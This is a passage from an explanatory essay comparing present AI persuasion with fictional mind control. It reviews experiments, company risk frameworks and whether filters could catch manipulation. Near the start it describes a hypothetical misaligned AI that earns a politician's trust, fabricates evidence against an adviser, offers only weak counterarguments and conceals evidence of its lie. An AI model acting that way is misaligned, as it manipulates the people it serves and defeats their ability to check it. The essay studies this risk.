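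*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a different route to persuasion, through trust that an AI has earned. In its hypothetical example, a politician's AI warns about an infrastructure bill. The politician ignores the warning, and the state spends $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely claims that a long-serving adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Remarks by staff, a think-tank report and letters from constituents all seem to confirm the claim, but the AI has shaped or fabricated much of this evidence. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

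Given everything the politician knows, believing the AI is reasonable. Rivals who double-checked all its advice would work more slowly and might lose to those who didn't. Such an AI probably could not convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but it would rarely need people to believe anything so obviously false.

The scenario assumes a lot: the AI already wants to deceive, other AIs either help it or fail to expose it, and nobody has taken precautions. The post itself suggests some precautions, such as restricting the memory that copies of an AI share and enabling rival AIs to report each other's lies.

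The politician can also still judge information, although the AI has corrupted nearly all of it. A frank conversation with the adviser, or one source that the AI had not touched, might reveal the lie. With mature YGBM, the politician would believe the accusation whatever the adviser said. Independent sources of information are therefore a real defence against a deceptive AI, but they would be almost useless to someone whom Vaz already controls.

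### Could a filter catch manipulation?

If people cannot always recognise manipulation, they might use their own AIs to screen what they read. One hopeful argument is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose an attacker's AI writes a thousand messages and sends the one it predicts will mislead the reader most. An equally capable AI working for the reader can make the same prediction, then block the message, attach a warning or explain how it misleads.

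More exactly, let *X* be the judgement a person would reach after ideal reflection, and *X′* the judgement they actually reach. Their AI uses *X′* to estimate *X*. The attacker sends a message to push *X′* upwards, hoping to raise the estimate too. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, it can foresee the push and correct for it. For example, if the message adds about 10 points to people's rating of a policy, whatever the policy's merits, the AI treats the person's rating of 70 as roughly 60. The attacker therefore cannot expect to move the AI's estimate in any chosen direction. But the message still changes the person's own opinion, so the AI must also block or explain it.

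This argument is weak because it assumes that the defending AI knows everything the attacker knows. In the nougat test, anyone who studied the broadcast without knowing about the virus would have found nothing wrong with it, so equal intelligence is not enough. Ordinary persuaders can have private knowledge too. A company that has talked to someone every day for years may know which harmless-looking remark will affect that person, while an outside filter would not.

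Philosophical and moral arguments are also hard to filter. An attacker could hold a seemingly normal conversation about ethics, and at each step choose, from several things an honest person might say, the one most likely to lead to a particular conclusion. The filter can't examine the remarks the attacker discarded. It may eventually detect that the chosen remarks all favor the same conclusion, but so do the remarks of an honest person with a good case. To tell the two apart, the filter would need a reliable test of which arguments are sound, and nobody has one for hard moral questions.

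A filter could instead flag any change of mind that seems out of character. That might catch some victims, but it would also flag people who had changed their minds for good reasons. They might keep quiet about new ideas for fear that other people's filters would mark them as compromised. Moral progress would then be limited to changes of mind that the filters classed as in character.

Epistemic security therefore requires ordinary people to have filters about as capable as the attackers' systems, with access to much of the same information. The filters must also be independent of the persuader. The politician's AI is a filter as well as an adviser, which is how it hides the evidence against its own lie.

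### How AI companies have classified persuasion

OpenAI once had a risk category whose top level came close to YGBM. In December 2023 its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. The highest level was for a model whose content could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other measures, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

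Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold was for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A model could cross it even if many people resisted the manipulation. The threshold therefore covers the gradual harm that Kokotajlo and Barnes feared, if the harm is severe enough and somebody is misusing the model. It less clearly covers an AI that flatters its users only because they reward it for doing so.

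## How close do present AI systems come to YGBM?

In text conversations, present AI systems change minds better than expert humans do, but no experiment has found anything like a compulsion. People rarely notice the influence, which is the closest similarity to YGBM. The biggest difference is that people who don't want to be persuaded can stop talking to a chatbot.

How close present AI systems come to YGBM depends on five properties of their influence: what share of people it affects, how precisely someone can choose the resulting belief or desire, whether the target notices, whether it works on unwilling people, and how long it lasts. Most experiments measure something simpler, the persuasive effect, which is the average difference in belief or behaviour between people who received a message and a comparison group.

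### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that Clark reported. The researchers came from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Stanford and the London School of Economics. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

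In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The expert debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

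| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It improved their results by about one point, which could be chance.

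The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the conditions, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The slower AI also seemed less enjoyable and less understanding, so the number of claims may not fully explain the difference. Still, the AI's advantage seems to come much more from debating very fast than from a new way of influencing the mind.

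In the fourth experiment, AI competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had collected for between 2016 and 2023. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Clark gave a smaller gap, from the first version of the study. This is a large difference in real behaviour, though people may give away a pound they have just received more readily than their savings.

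### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive (*g* = 0.02, *p* = .530).

Hedges' *g* puts studies that used different scales into a common unit:

*g* = *J* × (AI average − human average) / *s*

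Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, and *J* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a *g* of 0.02 would mean that AI was ahead by half a point. The *p* value means that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big 53% of the time. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters would be a *g* of about 0.18.

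The review and the newer experiments can both be right. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025, and some of the models tested were as old as GPT-3. Seven of their twelve comparisons used a single fixed message, so the AI could not answer objections or add facts over several replies. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average may not hold for a particular model or setting. When the researchers adjusted for model, format and topic, fixed messages did worse than conversations, although twelve comparisons are too few to be sure of this.

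An October 2026 experiment with 835 people fits this explanation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found that fixed texts by GPT-4, a model from 2023, were no more persuasive than neutral text, even though the researchers had tailored them to each reader.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. They separated four possible sources of persuasive power:

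- **Post-training**, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Two releases of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Prompting** raised it by up to 27%. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could.
- **Model size** added about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power used for training.
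- **Personalisation** added about 0.4 points, and never more than one.

The last result counts against Kokotajlo's expectation that AI would become much more persuasive by matching its tactics to each kind of person. But the models in this study had only a few facts about people's backgrounds and opinions, far fewer than a long-term companion would have.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. About 81% of all the claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. A model told to invent information was no more persuasive, so lying does not seem to explain the effect. More likely, a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. Audiences have little protection against false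 claims, since participants in the 2026 experiments were hardly any more likely to suspect dishonesty when a persuader made more of them.

### How many people change their minds?

In the 2026 study, AI moved people by about 13 points on average, but that average could come from very different results. Suppose everyone's support for a policy starts at 30 out of 100. If everyone moves equally, they finish at 43 and still lean against the policy. The average shift is also 13 points if one person in five moves to 95 and nobody else moves. Compelled belief would put everyone near 100, an average shift of about 70 points.

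The results fall between these extremes. Among people who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Some people who switched would probably have changed their answer without the conversation. Slightly more than half still did not support the policy immediately after talking to the AI.

Preferences between well-known candidates move less. In an experiment described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The shift would have changed few votes unless a few people moved a long way.

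The largest effect comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a catalogue as sponsored and let 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book to keep. With a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did, an increase of roughly 39 percentage points. Participants had little at stake, however, since most people in every version of the experiment would rather have had a dollar than the book.

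All these figures come from paid research participants. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects would be visible by now, and they are not. This is a fair challenge, but the effects could be hard to see, and campaigns may have only just begun to use AI persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described American campaigns in October 2026 as still experimenting with AI texting.

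AI falls well short of YGBM on this property. It can persuade a large minority of its listeners, and sometimes a majority when they care little about the choice.

### Choosing the belief

A chatbot can argue for or against anything that someone can put into words. In this respect it is ahead of Vaz, who cannot yet impose a conviction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. The models raised belief in the theory when told to promote it and lowered belief when told to debunk it. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened the promotion, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theory.

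An AI's controller can choose the message but not how strongly each person will believe it or what they will do about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested chatbots that tried to get people to sign real petitions while hiding that aim. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the work showed attitudes and behaviour need not change together. The fact-heavy style that works best on opinions was less effective at producing political action.

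In October 2026 Tech Policy Press reported, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, that eight US state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, among other harms. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the allegations are true, ChatGPT has left some users with much stronger false beliefs than any experiment has produced. But that would be closer to an accident than to semantic control, because nobody chose the delusions and ChatGPT does not produce them in most users.

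AI is therefore very precise about what it argues for and imprecise about the result.

### Would the target notice?

In the book experiment, only 22% of people who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias, and this fell to 15% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions. Most people, like Vaz's victims, took the desire for their own and stood by their choice. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a dollar fell by only about five percentage points.

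However, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7% when the chatbot had to be subtle. Concealment may weaken political persuasion much more. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks it had shifted their answers to a yes-or-no question by one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21. The stealthy arguments may look weaker than they were because the topic seldom came up, but a hidden persuader in ordinary life would also have to wait for the topic to come up.

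*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot's purpose was to persuade them reduced its effect, even though 98% of the control group knew that they were talking to a chatbot. A similar warning did little in the book experiment, where 55.5% chose a sponsored book despite "Sponsored" labels and advance notice. People may resist a political argument when they know its purpose, but not mind a sales pitch for a book they might enjoy anyway.

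Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations on everyday topics with five models and found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63% of human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, and encouragement also counted, so an ordinary helpful answer would often qualify. Other AI models played the users, so the study could not show whether the replies would change a person's mind.

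Covert political campaigns show that hiding the source of a message isn't enough to make it persuasive. The Record's October 2026 article *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned accounts behind two such campaigns. According to OpenAI, the Russian one ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of its claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian one placed or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fake journalists, but its AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention. OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and a more successful one might still be running. In these two, AI mainly supplied forged documents and cheap text for familiar kinds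 of deception.

AI comes closer to YGBM in being hard to notice than in any other property, though its influence usually weakens as it becomes harder to notice. Disguising Vaz's trigger as an advertisement for something else doesn't weaken it.

### People who do not want to be persuaded

AI is good at persuading people who disagree with it. In the expert study, its lead over humans was largest with the participants who were most opposed at the start. But these participants had agreed to a conversation, and many real opponents would not. David Rand, who has run several of the main experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot has to get people to engage with it before it can persuade them. For the same reason, Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

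Those who do engage may lower their guard. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The questions included minor ones, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may defend deeper commitments more vigorously. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation reduced the AI's influence.

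Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points out that people can inspect and reject the reasons a persuader gives them. YGBM's victims have no such choice. The book buyers come closest to being unwilling targets, since they had asked for help, not a sales pitch, but they could still pick another book, and almost four in ten did. Present AI has no equivalent of a trigger that works on someone who refuses to listen.

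### How long the effect lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2025 study a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In the follow-up to the expert study, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on new donations. False beliefs may also be easy to undo, because corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues' models had encouraged.

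The effect of present AI persuasion therefore lasts months at most for the typical person, and most of it fades sooner. Vinge does not say how long a YGBM belief would last, but Vaz could renew one with another broadcast. Barnes suggested that a chatbot could try to renew its influence each time somebody used it. Kalla's eight weeks of repeated arguments, the best test of that idea so far, had almost no effect.
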